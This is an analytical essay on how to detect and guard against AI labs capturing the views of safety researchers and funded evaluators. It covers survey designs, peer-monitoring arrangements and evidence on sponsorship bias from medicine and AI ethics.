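An investigator can test for self-censorship by asking two randomly chosen groups the same questions, with one group answering anonymously and the other knowing that its answers will appear under their names. If the anonymous group is more critical of the labs, some people are probably hiding their views. If the groups agree, self-censorship is less likely, but motivated reasoning remains possible, because people who have persuaded themselves will give the same answer either way.

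Comparing existing anonymous surveys with public statements works less well, since different people take part. When Bensinger surveyed people working on long-term AI risk in 2021, a commenter on his results found that the average would have ranked around fourth highest among about 15 earlier estimates, many of which came from people at the same organisations. A second commenter suspected that people lower their public estimates to avoid seeming weird, and had noticed this in two of their own conversations. The first commenter replied that three earlier anonymous surveys had also produced lower figures than Bensinger's, so anonymity couldn't easily explain the difference. The pressure that Bensinger and the second commenter described comes from the risk of sounding like a crank when giving a high probability of disaster in public, not from labs.

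Lab employees could sign the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 with or without their names. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the public list from 28 July, with 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones (24%). The list gives each anonymous signatory's employer, so anyone could compare this percentage across labs.

Such a comparison would be weak evidence about fear of employers. Dario Amodei signed the letter, and Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a statement by OpenAI supporting the letter's aim. Joseph Carlsmith, who had expected to favour stronger regulation than Anthropic did, signed by name after joining the company. Signing fits his earlier views, but his chief executive agreed with him on this occasion. A letter that management opposed would be a better test.

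Even an anonymous survey may not feel safe in a small field, where an employer and a job title can identify someone. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) kept its respondents' demographic data private for this reason. A list experiment offers more protection because respondents never answer the sensitive question directly.

In a list experiment, one random group might read four harmless statements, such as "I have published a paper this year", and report only how many are true of them. The other group reads the same four and a sensitive one, such as "I think my closest lab partner is taking unacceptable risks". Then:

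estimated share who hold the sensitive view = average count with the fifth statement − average count without it

If the averages are 2.4 and 2.1, about 30% hold the sensitive view, but nobody knows which people they are. The method assumes that people count honestly and that the fifth statement doesn't change their answers to the other four. It also doesn't protect anyone for whom all five statements are true, so the harmless ones should rarely all be true of the same person.

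The protection comes at a high price in precision. With 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in the counts, the standard error of the estimate is:

√(1²/100 + 1²/100) ≈ 0.14

The 95% confidence interval around an estimate of 30% would run from about 2% to 58%. Asking the same 200 people directly would give a standard error of only about 0.03, if they answered truthfully. Reducing the list experiment's standard error to 0.05 would take 800 people in each group, or 1,600 in total. The September 2025 tally of the field and Glass.ai's count of lab safety staff add up to fewer than 1,500 people, even before allowing for overlap. Investigators could make the estimate more precise by choosing harmless statements for which most people would give a similar total. If this lowered the standard deviation to 0.7, the standard error with 200 people would fall to 0.1.

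A list experiment of this size could therefore find no hidden criticism even if a quarter of the field were keeping quiet, so such a finding would be only weak reassurance.

### People who join, stay and leave

One can survey the same people over time and compare how much views change among those who join a lab and those who don't, a method economists call difference in differences. Suppose that people who join lower their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 12%, while similar people outside go from 20% to 17%. News that reached everyone might account for 3 points of the 8-point fall, and the job for the other 5.

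Comparing researchers who join AI labs with those who don't tests for capture only if both groups' views would probably have changed in the same way had nobody changed jobs. Researchers whose worries are already fading may be the ones who apply to labs. Surveying everyone at least twice before any of them apply would show whether the two groups' views were already diverging.

Another test is whether researchers become more critical of a lab after they leave it. If they do, the lab may have been influencing their views or their willingness to state them. But some leave because they have already become critical, and others take jobs where criticism of the lab is popular. Former employees who move to unrelated work are therefore more informative than those who join a rival or a campaign group.

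If the views of researchers who join labs and those who stay outside change equally, employment itself probably has little effect. Labs could still be influencing both groups through grants and shared offices, so the outsiders should include some people who have neither.

### Forecasting records

A researcher who trusts her lab too much should underestimate how often things go wrong there. An investigator could ask her every few months for the probability of specific events, such as an outsider finding a serious flaw in the lab's security by a given date. The direction of her errors matters more for detecting capture than their size. The usual measure of accuracy, the Brier score, doesn't show direction because it squares each error. It is the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

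It takes many forecasts to see a pattern. Suppose a researcher gives each of 40 independent bad outcomes a 10% chance. If she is right, about four should happen, and there is only about a 4% chance of eight or more, so eight or more would suggest she was too optimistic. But even if the true chance of each were 20%, eight or more would happen only 56% of the time, so the test would often miss her error. Outside forecasters need to answer the same questions, because people with no ties to the lab could be making the same mistake.

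The main confounder is bad luck that affects many questions at once. One security failure could make a dozen forecasts wrong, and 40 questions would then provide much less evidence than the calculation assumes. A good record also covers only questions that have been settled. Someone can forecast next year's product delays accurately and still be too hopeful about superintelligence, on which nobody has a record.

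The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, collects suitable data through a panel called LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel, which gathers monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and elsewhere. In one round, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute asked about technology companies' valuations and hiring, subjects on which lab employees with shares might be tempted to be optimistic. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that early results showed no systematic differences between the beliefs of industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy professionals, but that the typical expert expected much less progress than the leaders of the top AI companies. The leaders' commercial interests could explain that difference,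 but so could their better information, and no one can tell which explains more until their forecasts can be checked against what happened.

### What existing surveys show

No published study appears to have followed AI safety researchers from before they joined a lab until after they left. A few surveys compare people in different jobs at one point in time.

Bensinger's survey is the closest to a comparison of safety researchers by employer. He sent it to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and other organisations in May 2021, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted. MIRI staff gave an average of 80%, and OpenAI staff about 21%. The average was 28% for everyone who named an employer other than MIRI, including OpenAI staff, and 45% for those who named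 no employer.

OpenAI's researchers were thus less worried than most, but this is very weak evidence that OpenAI made them so. Only 27 people named an employer, five of them from MIRI, and nobody named DeepMind. Bensinger also invited people who had recently left OpenAI, but the published results don't show their answers separately. Researchers at MIRI and OpenAI probably disagreed before they took their jobs and chose different employers partly for that reason.

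Who is surveyed and how the question is asked can change the result a lot. Another survey from around the same time had 75 respondents, and only one of the 43 who named an employer worked at MIRI. Its average estimate of existential catastrophe from AI was 23%, compared with 40% in Bensinger's, even though it covered more kinds of disaster. Its respondents chose from a list of probabilities, with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, while Bensinger let people write any number.

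Schuett and colleagues asked about conduct instead of risk. In spring 2023 they invited 92 experts to rate 50 safety practices from −2 (strongly disagree that labs should do this) to 2 (strongly agree), and 51 answered. The lab employees among them were more favourable overall than people in universities or civil society:

| Practice | Labs (25 people) | Universities (13) | Civil society (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
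| Average of all 50 | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Give independent researchers access to released models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Let other labs scrutinise a model | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Tell a government body before releasing a powerful model | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Tell the people affected before releasing one | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The overall result doesn't fit the idea that lab employees care less about safety. It doesn't clear the labs either, because some of the 50 practices were things that labs already did, and it is easy to agree with a general statement. The statistical test for the overall difference also pooled ratings from all the questions, so one enthusiastic person could count up to 50 times. This makes the difference look more certain than it is.

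Lab employees supported notifying governments before a release less than others did. They also gave less support to pausing development when a model shows dangerous abilities, rating it 1.4 on average, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. Both practices would limit labs. But lab employees were more supportive than others of a rule against releasing models far more capable than any existing ones, which would also limit labs. None of these differences on individual practices was statistically significant.

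Larger surveys cover AI researchers in general, few of whom specialise in safety. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) found a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI causes human extinction, both in industry and in universities. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes 3,718 answers to an open question about what worried researchers most. Only 3% named existential risk, and the share was again similar in industry and universities. The two results are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and worry more about something likelier.

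Industry researchers did stand out on a question with more immediate commercial consequences. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 25% of them thought AI companies should be free to train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academic researchers agreed with the public and were even more likely to say that companies needed the creator's explicit permission. The gap is small and could come from selection, but it suggests that tests for capture should include questions about policies that affect a lab's revenue, since asking only about extinction might miss the effect.

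LEAP will run for three years, so it might eventually fill part of the gap. Its eighth round was the first to repeat a question from round one, as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains. If the institute records when panellists change employers, it could compare their forecasts before and after. However, only 57 of the 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were industry professionals, so very few safety researchers are likely to join or leave a lab during the study.

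### Design for a full study

A better study would recruit people before they had ties to a lab. Universities and safety training programmes could invite everyone about to apply for a first job in the field. Participants would answer two surveys six months apart before applying anywhere, then one every six months for three years, including after they left a job.

The main comparison would be between people who joined labs and people who received similar offers but went elsewhere. The second group should include some whose new employers took no money from labs. Training programmes could run a stronger test by randomly assigning applicants who are equally willing to work with a mentor inside or outside a lab. This would rule out selection as an explanation for later differences.

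The sample size needed depends on how much people's answers vary. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, held in February 2026, 59 people gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with a standard deviation of 24.2 percentage points. With that much variation, a single survey would need about 370 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between groups. Measuring each person's change from a baseline would require far fewer. If people's first and last answers had a correlation of 0.8, detecting the same difference would take about 150 people per group, or 185 if a fifth dropped out. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 37 per group. A group of 185 new lab employees would be half the size of Glass.ai's count of safety staff at the four largest labs, so the study would need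 several years and the labs' cooperation.

Participants would estimate risk twice, once without and once with other people's opinions taken into account. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, asked 17 safety experts to avoid deferring to others as far as possible, but people who defer to their colleagues may not form separate views. Asking for both estimates would show whether a new employee had changed her own mind or had just started trusting her colleagues. Participants would also rate conduct with the labs' names swapped, make short-term forecasts, and say which costly rules they would support. Some questions should cover subjects that a lab job provides no relevant information about, such as how a rival's lobbying should affect trust in that rival.

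To measure learning, experts without lab ties would sign confidentiality agreements and read the incident reports and test results that new employees had seen. They would give their estimates before and after reading. Someone other than the lab would have to choose the documents. If the experts' views moved as far as the employees', the evidence alone could explain the change in the employees' views.

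The investigators would publish their analysis plan before seeing any results. They would calculate the difference in differences between joiners and the comparison group, counting people who left a lab early as joiners so that the departure of critics couldn't hide a change. They would analyse selection separately by comparing the first surveys of people who joined labs with those of applicants who didn't.

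The evidence would count against capture if three things happened:

- On subjects where employees had no special information, their views moved no more than 5 points further towards the lab than the comparison group's. The whole 95% confidence interval would have to lie within 5 points of zero. With 150 people per group it would extend about 3.5 points each way, so the estimate itself would have to be within 1.5 points.
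- Employees didn't become more lenient towards their own lab when the investigators swapped the names.
- The outside experts who read the lab's documents changed their views about as much as the employees did.

A shift of 5 points or more on topics with no new information, together with growing leniency towards the employer, would be strong evidence of capture in the group, but it wouldn't identify which employees the lab had captured. Volunteers might also be unusually confident of their independence, and regularly answering questions about their own views could make them more careful than their colleagues.

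### Testing the labs' critics

Groups that take no lab money still have donors, audiences and friends, so the same tests apply to them. An investigator could check whether a campaign group makes its most alarming claims just before it asks for donations, or whether its staff give lower estimates of risk when they answer anonymously. She could adapt the test that swaps labs' names by giving campaigners two versions of a badly designed experiment, one with an alarming result and one with a reassuring one, to see whether they find the flaws equally often. New employees of campaign groups should also take part in the long study. If their estimates of risk rise on subjects where they have learned nothing new, that would be the same kind of evidence as a lab employee's estimates falling under the same conditions.

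Bensinger applied part of this standard to himself. He warned that some respondents might have given high estimates because they knew he worked at MIRI and was worried about AI. He also checked whether his colleagues were more likely to respond than others. MIRI staff made up 15% of the people he invited and 19% of the respondents who named an employer, a difference too small to explain much of the average estimate.

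Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a similar suspicion about AI Impacts, which produced *Thousands of AI Authors*. Some of AI Impacts' funding comes from supporters of effective altruism who have also backed campaigns about existential risk, and critics suggested this may have influenced how it worded its questions. Katja Grace, its lead researcher, replied that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers are concerned about such risks. AI Impacts could easily test the critics' claim by letting them write half the questions and assigning each version to respondents at random. If respondents gave similar estimates on both versions, the wording would not explain the result.

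Another test could use the February 2026 survey of safety leaders, in which attendees said that work on people using AI to seize power deserved more resources. A commenter complained that the organisers had invited mostly like-minded people and given them memos recommending more of this work. One of those who ran the survey replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, but did not have the full data. If the organisers recorded when people opened the memos and when they submitted their answers, those records would show whether people who answered before reading the memos gave different answers from those who answered afterwards.

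## Can researchers guard themselves and one another against capture?

A study like that would take years, and its results would describe groups rather than individuals, but a researcher with a job offer from a lab has to decide within weeks. Several people have proposed precautions she could take alone or with a few friends. Nobody appears to have tested them on AI safety researchers, but psychologists have tried similar ones on other people.

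### Ngo's norms

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo asks researchers to choose as if they were also choosing for many other people. Colleagues may copy someone who joins a lab, or feel freer to do the same. People who think alike also tend to make the same decision without consulting one another. Ngo thinks it is worse to underestimate one's influence than to overestimate it, because people who underestimate it make choices that matter much more than they realise.

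The rule weakens a common argument for taking a lab job, that somebody less careful would otherwise fill it. If 50 safety researchers each accept a job for that reason, many of them will have displaced one another, and independent groups will have lost 50 people. Ngo compares this reasoning to that of an investor who thinks the stock market is in a bubble but plans to sell just before it bursts, overlooking everyone else who plans to do the same.

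Ngo admits that the rule is blunt, especially for people in unusual positions, but he would rather they applied it too often than too rarely. A researcher could also use the rule to justify joining the lab, out of fear that if all 50 refused, the lab might fill its safety teams with people who worried less about catastrophe.

Ngo also wants people to publish the cruxes for their more complicated decisions, and to say so publicly when events disprove a crux or they stop relying on it. He prefers statements by individuals because no particular person has to answer for a group's statement. Ngo argues that if Dario Amodei had publicly discussed his intention that Anthropic wouldn't advance AI capabilities, the company's staff and outsiders could have responded better when it began to advance them.

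His standard for his own work is that research is reliably valuable if people of high integrity conduct it to gain deep scientific understanding. Readers might struggle to tell whether he breaks this standard, because they would first have to agree on who has integrity.

Ngo's remaining norm is that people should sometimes move away from money, prestige or power. He credits MIRI with keeping its research private by default for fear of speeding up AI. He also credits an independent researcher known as Janus, who knew about chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to reason in steps) more than a year before it became common and, as Ngo understands it, chose not to publicise it widely. He doesn't accept charitable giving as a sign that someone will act with integrity, and he thinks criticising powerful people when few others dare to is much stronger evidence.

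### Money, friends and time away

Promising to give away extra pay can show researchers a bias they hadn't noticed in themselves. In *Jay Bailey's Shortform*, Bailey describes applying for several jobs, including one on Google DeepMind's safety team. He thought incentives affected him less than they affect most people, but realised that most people who join labs probably think the same about themselves. He therefore promised himself and several people close to him that if he joined a lab, he would give away everything it paid him above what he could have earned elsewhere. Almost at once, he became much less interested in the DeepMind job, which he hadn't yet been offered.

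Bailey already lived well below his means and hadn't realized that the salary attracted him. He now recommends the same promise to anyone who joins a lab to reduce the risk of extinction. He has also given people permission to ask him, even in front of others, whether he is keeping his promise.

One commenter suggested that imagining large donations feels like losing money, which people dislike more than they enjoy an equal gain. If so, Bailey's loss of interest exaggerates how much the salary had been swaying him. Another commenter pointed out that the promise to donate could become a reason to join a lab if the money would pay for valuable work that nobody else would fund.

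Besides planning to live cheaply enough to leave Anthropic, Joseph Carlsmith wanted to remain comfortable even if the company's shares lost their value. He noted that he owned other AI-related shares, so he would have a stake in the industry whether or not he worked at a lab. Outside researchers with similar investments have the same problem, though their decisions are less likely to affect share prices.

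*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* warns that working long hours with people who have the same kind of pay makes it hard to think clearly about safety. Friends in other fields could help, but researchers may lose touch with them. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* announces a project on how deeper involvement in the field affects relationships with relatives, partners, friends and former colleagues. The project will also explore what researchers can learn from those people about how the field looks from outside. People outside the field may notice changes that colleagues consider normal.

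Planned breaks would give a researcher time to reconsider her job away from her colleagues. American bank regulators advise banks to make employees in sensitive posts take two consecutive weeks off each year, because a colleague who covers for them may discover fraud. A change of opinion leaves no false entries for a colleague to find, so a researcher would have to use the time deliberately, for example by rereading what she wrote before she joined the lab and talking to people who disagree with her. Two weeks may also be too short. Ngo left DeepMind in 2020 to do conceptual research at Cambridge, with less money and prestige, but he joined OpenAI the following year.

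### Asking other people to judge

In 2026, a researcher leaving METR for OpenAI published a list of his opinions the day before he started, because he might later change his mind or find them harder to express. He said he had drafted conditions for quitting, and that he would probably resign or move to safer work inside the company if his team couldn't publish anything meaningful within four to six months. He was also open in principle to letting a committee of friends decide whether his work did more harm than good and press him to quit if it did, but he expected this to be difficult in practice.

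A commenter explained that OpenAI would tell the researcher how his work improved safety, but much less about how it helped the company build more capable models. His friends would know even less, so a committee that relied on his account would be judging from evidence the company had selected.

Outsiders can avoid some of this problem by examining a lab's arguments directly. Carlsmith says his team at Open Philanthropy set a standard for its AI research that a thoughtful reader who didn't trust the organisation should be able to follow the reasoning and either be persuaded or show where it went wrong. The team expected few people to read that closely, but thought that making it possible would keep its own thinking healthy. Lab employees who expected similar scrutiny might be more careful about calling a model safe. Such scrutiny works only if the lab publishes enough evidence for outsiders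 to find a mistake.

### A year of peer monitoring

This hypothetical example combines several of these proposals. In January a researcher joins a lab to work on detecting misbehaviour by AI agents. She chooses three monitors: a critic of the lab who advised her not to take the job, an old friend who is a hospital doctor, and an employee on another team at the lab who can read the same confidential documents. Before her first day she gives them a written record.

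| Question | Her answer in January |
|---|---|
| How likely is an AI catastrophe within ten years? | 20% |
| How acceptable is the lab's lobbying, from 0 to 10? | 3 |
| What is her crux for joining? | The lab won't release a model that fails its containment test |
| What are the weakest points in her case for joining? | Her work may mainly help to sell agents; the salary tempts her |
| What should reassure her? | Outside experts try for a year to break the containment and fail |
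| How long could she live without a salary? | 12 months |

She shows the arrangement to the lab's lawyers. They agree in writing that she may discuss her opinions and anything the lab has published, but not unpublished tests, incidents or plans. A verbal understanding would be risky, given Tomek Korbak's account of why OpenAI dismissed him. Her estimate could also reveal confidential information. If it suddenly jumped to 60%, the critic would guess that something had happened, so she reports it only at reviews fixed in advance.

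The monitors meet her every three months. She answers the January questions again before looking at her old answers. The monitors also ask her what the best argument for leaving is, what she last opposed at work, and which criticisms she has decided not to make in public. If she can't discuss something, she says so, and they note the omission without guessing what she left out.

By April her estimate has fallen to 17%, and she says the reason is confidential. Her colleague reads the documents and, with the lawyers' permission, tells the others only that he finds them reassuring too.

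In July the lab releases a model and reports in its system card that the model failed part of the containment test. This disproves her crux. She says that part of the test was badly designed, but the critic points out that she called the whole test fair in January. Under the rules they agreed on at the start, she has two weeks to write an explanation. Each monitor then says whether she would have accepted it from a rival lab, and two say no.

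The monitors can't make her resign, but under the agreement she must ask her managers for a new test, announce that her crux has failed, and set a date for deciding whether to leave, for which she chooses October. Her public statement uses only information from the system card, so it reveals nothing confidential.

By October the lab has repaired the test and the model has passed, so she stays. But she now rates the lobbying 6 out of 10 and can't name anything she has learned about it. The doctor has noticed that she says "we" when she defends the company's policies. She agrees to stop commenting publicly on the lab's lobbying and to refer journalists to people with no ties to it.

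At the last review, the following January, she estimates a 14% chance of catastrophe. The monitors can't agree whether she has learned something or the lab has captured her, and they record the disagreement. She renews the arrangement but replaces her colleague, who is now her manager.

### What happened when experimenters intervened

The idea of having the researcher list weak points comes from an experiment on lawsuits. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff returned to the injured motorcyclist's case, in which students who knew their side had made biased guesses about the judge's award. Before negotiating, some students now read about the bias and then listed the weaknesses of their own case. The motorcyclists' guesses were about $21,800 higher than the drivers' without this exercise and about $4,700 higher with it. The share of pairs that failed to settle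 was 35% without the exercise and 4% with it.

Listing the weaknesses in their own case probably helped people more than the warning about bias did. In another experiment in Babcock and Loewenstein's review, students who only read about the bias expected it in their opponents but didn't correct their own guesses. Writing an essay in support of the other side didn't help either. This suggests that a researcher should write down what is wrong with her own position, as well as attending talks on motivated reasoning or practising stating her critics' position.

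The result may not transfer fully to a lab. Both students had a file containing the facts that hurt their case, while a new employee may never see the worst facts about her lab. The experiment also showed only that the two sides moved closer together, not that they became more accurate.

If a researcher has others monitor her for capture, the critic among them should really disagree with her. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that contained a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. Sincere dissent stimulated more original thinking than any of the three versions of the role they tried, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. People may find it easier to dismiss an objection if they know the person raising it is only playing a role. But the study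 measured the thoughts people came up with, so it can't show that sincere dissent would reverse a bias that had built up over months.

Arguing with sincere opponents doesn't necessarily change anyone's mind. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a median estimate of 20%, while the sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records, gave 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their estimates.

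The exercise showed more precisely where the two groups disagreed, but neither moved much towards the other. Answering one of the best questions they found was expected to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one. The groups were closer on the broader question of whether AI would do humanity severe harm in the next thousand years. The concerned group's median forecast was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%.

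A researcher therefore shouldn't expect her critic to correct her bias. He is more useful for choosing questions and noticing when her answers change. The study also offers a rough comparison: if weeks of organised argument barely changed these participants' views, a large shift soon after someone joins a lab needs an explanation. However, the institute had picked people with firm opposing views, and a new employee's views may have been less firm to begin with.

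### Do incentives have to change first?

Jan Kulveit doubts that most people can keep refusing money and status. He thinks repeated sacrifice conflicts with their own strong motives, and that their beliefs usually shift until the rewarding choice looks harmless. Those who hold out often let fear of AI overrule all their other motives, which he compares to avoiding sex for fear of hell. He considers this unhealthy and a poor basis for original research.

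Kulveit also sees a problem in whom people admire. Ngo praises Daniel Kokotajlo for standing up to OpenAI, but Kokotajlo's warnings drew attention partly because he had worked there. If he had been more far-sighted, he would have refused the job, and few people would have heard of him. Ngo accepts that the money and prestige he gained from OpenAI should make readers more sceptical of him and his advice.

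One commenter replied that he would much rather stay alive than earn a few million dollars by making AI more powerful, so refusing was hardly a sacrifice. Kulveit thought this reasoning made sense for himself and tens of people he knew. Ngo answered that he doesn't need most people to reason this way, because a few leaders who behave well make it easier for others to do the same. He added that a small group that gives credit for restraint could gain influence quickly.

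Giving that credit is hard, because anyone can claim to have held back a brilliant idea. A commenter suggested posting a hash, a string of characters computed from a text, and releasing the text once other people had made the same discovery. This would prove when the idea was written down. Another commenter had considered this but thought that showing the idea was good would take too much writing, and perhaps experiments. Job offers are easier to verify. A funder could ask for the offer letter and favour applicants who had turned down a lab, though it would need to check that they had seriously considered the job.

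Kulveit is probably right about the field as a whole, since norms that only a few dozen people can follow won't protect thousands. But part of his objection doesn't apply to Bailey's promise, which requires one decision before the money arrives rather than a new sacrifice every month. The promise removes a financial incentive but does nothing about status or friendship.

### Monitors who share the bias

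A researcher will probably choose monitors she likes, and they may drift with her. One commenter warned a person considering Anthropic that resisting the company's incentives wouldn't be enough, because the incentives could still influence him through the opinions of colleagues who hadn't resisted them. If the researcher moves from 20% to 12% and a monitor moves from 22% to 14%, they will still be two points apart and may not notice that either has moved. The written record in the example would show the change.

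Adding monitors helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each has a 40% chance of missing a serious drift. Three independent monitors would all miss it 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), but three with exactly the same bias would all miss it 40% of the time. A critic, a doctor and a colleague won't be fully independent, since they all hear the researcher's account, but they are less alike than three members of her team.

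### Can monitoring punish honest changes of mind?

Monitors can also be biased against the lab. If they treat every reassuring conclusion as a sign of capture, the researcher will learn to hide what she thinks, and the monitors will end up enforcing an orthodoxy. Ngo's proposals carry some of this risk. He wants people's willingness to discuss past mistakes honestly to guide decisions about whom to fund and work with. A researcher who thought her work at a lab had been good might worry that she would lose a grant by saying so.

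The responses to the METR researcher's list show how quickly scrutiny can become pressure. One person who might count as a friend told him to quit and suggested he was mainly seeking importance and attention. The researcher later said the comments had been very stressful to read, though some had been very helpful. Another commenter thought he was probably making a mistake but wanted to encourage such posts, because many people join labs without announcing it and receive no scrutiny. Hostility towards people who explain why they joined a lab gives others a reason to keep quiet about joining one.

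Carlsmith sensibly refused to promise that his views would never move towards his colleagues', and no such arrangement should require that promise. Monitors should ask what caused a change and accept evidence that would have persuaded them too. They should examine a sudden rise in worry as closely as a sudden fall, and record their own estimates so that the researcher can question them in return. In the example, the objections were to an excuse the researcher wouldn't have accepted from a rival and to a change of opinion about lobbying that she couldn't explain, not to her lower estimate of the risk of catastrophe in itself.

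These rules won't help if the monitors control her next job, so none of them should be a future employer or grant-maker. The reviews should also stay private unless she agrees to publish them. Because the public can't tell whether a private review was serious or just a friendly chat, she could publish the questions and the monitors' names but keep her answers private.

### Should some people give up their public voice?

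One defence of Paul Christiano's place on the OpenAI Foundation's board was that some people can work inside powerful institutions and give up their public voice while others stay independent, so nobody has to do both jobs.

Insiders and outsiders could speak to different audiences. Insiders can use confidential evidence to explain a danger to a lab's leaders, while outsiders can warn governments and the public without risking a salary or breaking a contract. People are also more likely to believe that outsiders are neutral.

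One sceptic of this division often wondered what Christiano thought about new developments, and wasn't sure whose writing came closest to his views now that he posted so little. In a field with few well-known thinkers, public debate can lose a whole point of view when one of them becomes an insider. The division would also fail if the labs hired most of the outsiders, or if insiders stopped speaking publicly and then found that their managers ignored them.

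Ngo, discussing Christiano's time at OpenAI, also says that the worst problems arise when someone is unwilling to criticise his employer and other people, unaware of this, trust the employer as a result. An insider can reduce this danger by announcing on the first day which subjects she won't discuss. Carlsmith published his disagreements with Anthropic partly to show readers how far his taking the job was an endorsement. Someone who has agreed to say nothing about a lab's decisions should make that agreement public too, so that nobody mistakes her silence for approval.

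## How can outside organisations stay independent of labs that give them money or access?

A lab employee who has promised to stay silent can tell the public about that promise, and people can then look to outside organisations for criticism. But those organisations have ties too, because evaluators need access to the labs' models and non-profits need donors. Nobody has measured how much these ties change what AI evaluators report. The best evidence on how company money affects research comes from medicine.

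### Company money in medical research

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. It expressed each difference as a risk ratio, which here is the share of company-sponsored studies with some feature divided by the share of other studies with it.

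| Feature of the study | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 | Not rated |

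If 50 of 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of 100 company-sponsored studies did. If the two sets of studies were otherwise alike, sponsorship would account for about a fifth of the favourable company-sponsored results (1 − 1/1.27 = 21%).

Company-sponsored drug trials may differ from other trials, since a company might pay mainly for trials of drugs that already look promising. That could explain their better results, but not why their conclusions matched their own results less often than those of other trials did. Some of those conclusions seem to overstate the results.

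Cochrane's reviewers concluded that company sponsorship introduces a bias that standard checks of a study's methods miss. Company-sponsored studies did about as well as others at assigning patients to treatments fairly and following them up, and they more often reported satisfactory blinding, which keeps people from knowing who received which treatment. Part of the bias may come from what researchers choose to measure. In randomised trials, the link between company funding and good results appears mainly in drug trials that use a surrogate, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about. Some trials, for example, counted irregular heartbeats instead of deaths.

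An AI evaluator funded by a lab could run a well-designed test of the wrong thing, or find a serious fault and understate it. Readers of a lab-funded evaluation should therefore ask who chose the tests and compare the summary with the detailed results.

### Technology companies and AI ethics

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) looked for similar ties between technology companies and academics who study the ethics of AI. They searched the published CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Forty-nine had published at least one paper on AI ethics or fairness since 2015. Of the 33 whose CVs gave enough information, 19 (58%) had received a grant or award directly from a large technology company. The figure rises to 32 (97%) if it includes anyone who had ever worked for such a company or whose graduate studies one had helped to fund.

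The 97% figure includes professors whose only tie was an internship or a doctoral scholarship many years earlier, and it leaves out the 16 professors whose CVs were unclear. Professors working on any kind of AI were just as likely as ethicists to have received company grants (48 of the 83 with known funding, or 58%), so the companies don't seem to have singled out ethicists. Abdalla and Abdalla showed that ties were common, which is a reason to look for bias, but they didn't test whether professors with company money wrote friendlier papers.

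Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with the tobacco industry, which paid for research into other possible causes of lung cancer, including keeping pet birds. They accept that the comparison is imperfect, because most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and it is easier to point to a smoker's death than to show that a recommendation algorithm has damaged democracy. Documents from lawsuits exposed the tobacco companies' intentions, but no similar documents exist for technology companies, so Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that these companies set out to influence academics. They say they chose the comparison partly for the gut reaction it provokes. That reaction may get readers to take conflicts of interest seriously, but it isn't evidence about AI.

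A scientist can buy cigarettes to study, but has to ask the developer for access to an unreleased AI model. Abdalla and Abdalla favour sequestration, which means ending or severely limiting ties between companies and researchers instead of just disclosing them. An evaluator could cut her financial ties to labs, but if she also gave up access, she couldn't evaluate their unreleased models unless a law required labs to let her in.

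Companies also cite funding as a reason to doubt research when it suits them. Google once questioned critical research by a group called Campaign for Accountability because Oracle, which had an interest in hurting Google, had funded it. Google was right that this was worth knowing, and readers should also want to know when Google pays for research.

### FrontierMath and Epoch AI

In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch AI didn't say so publicly until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, said that the contract had prevented earlier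 disclosure, and that Epoch AI should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors.

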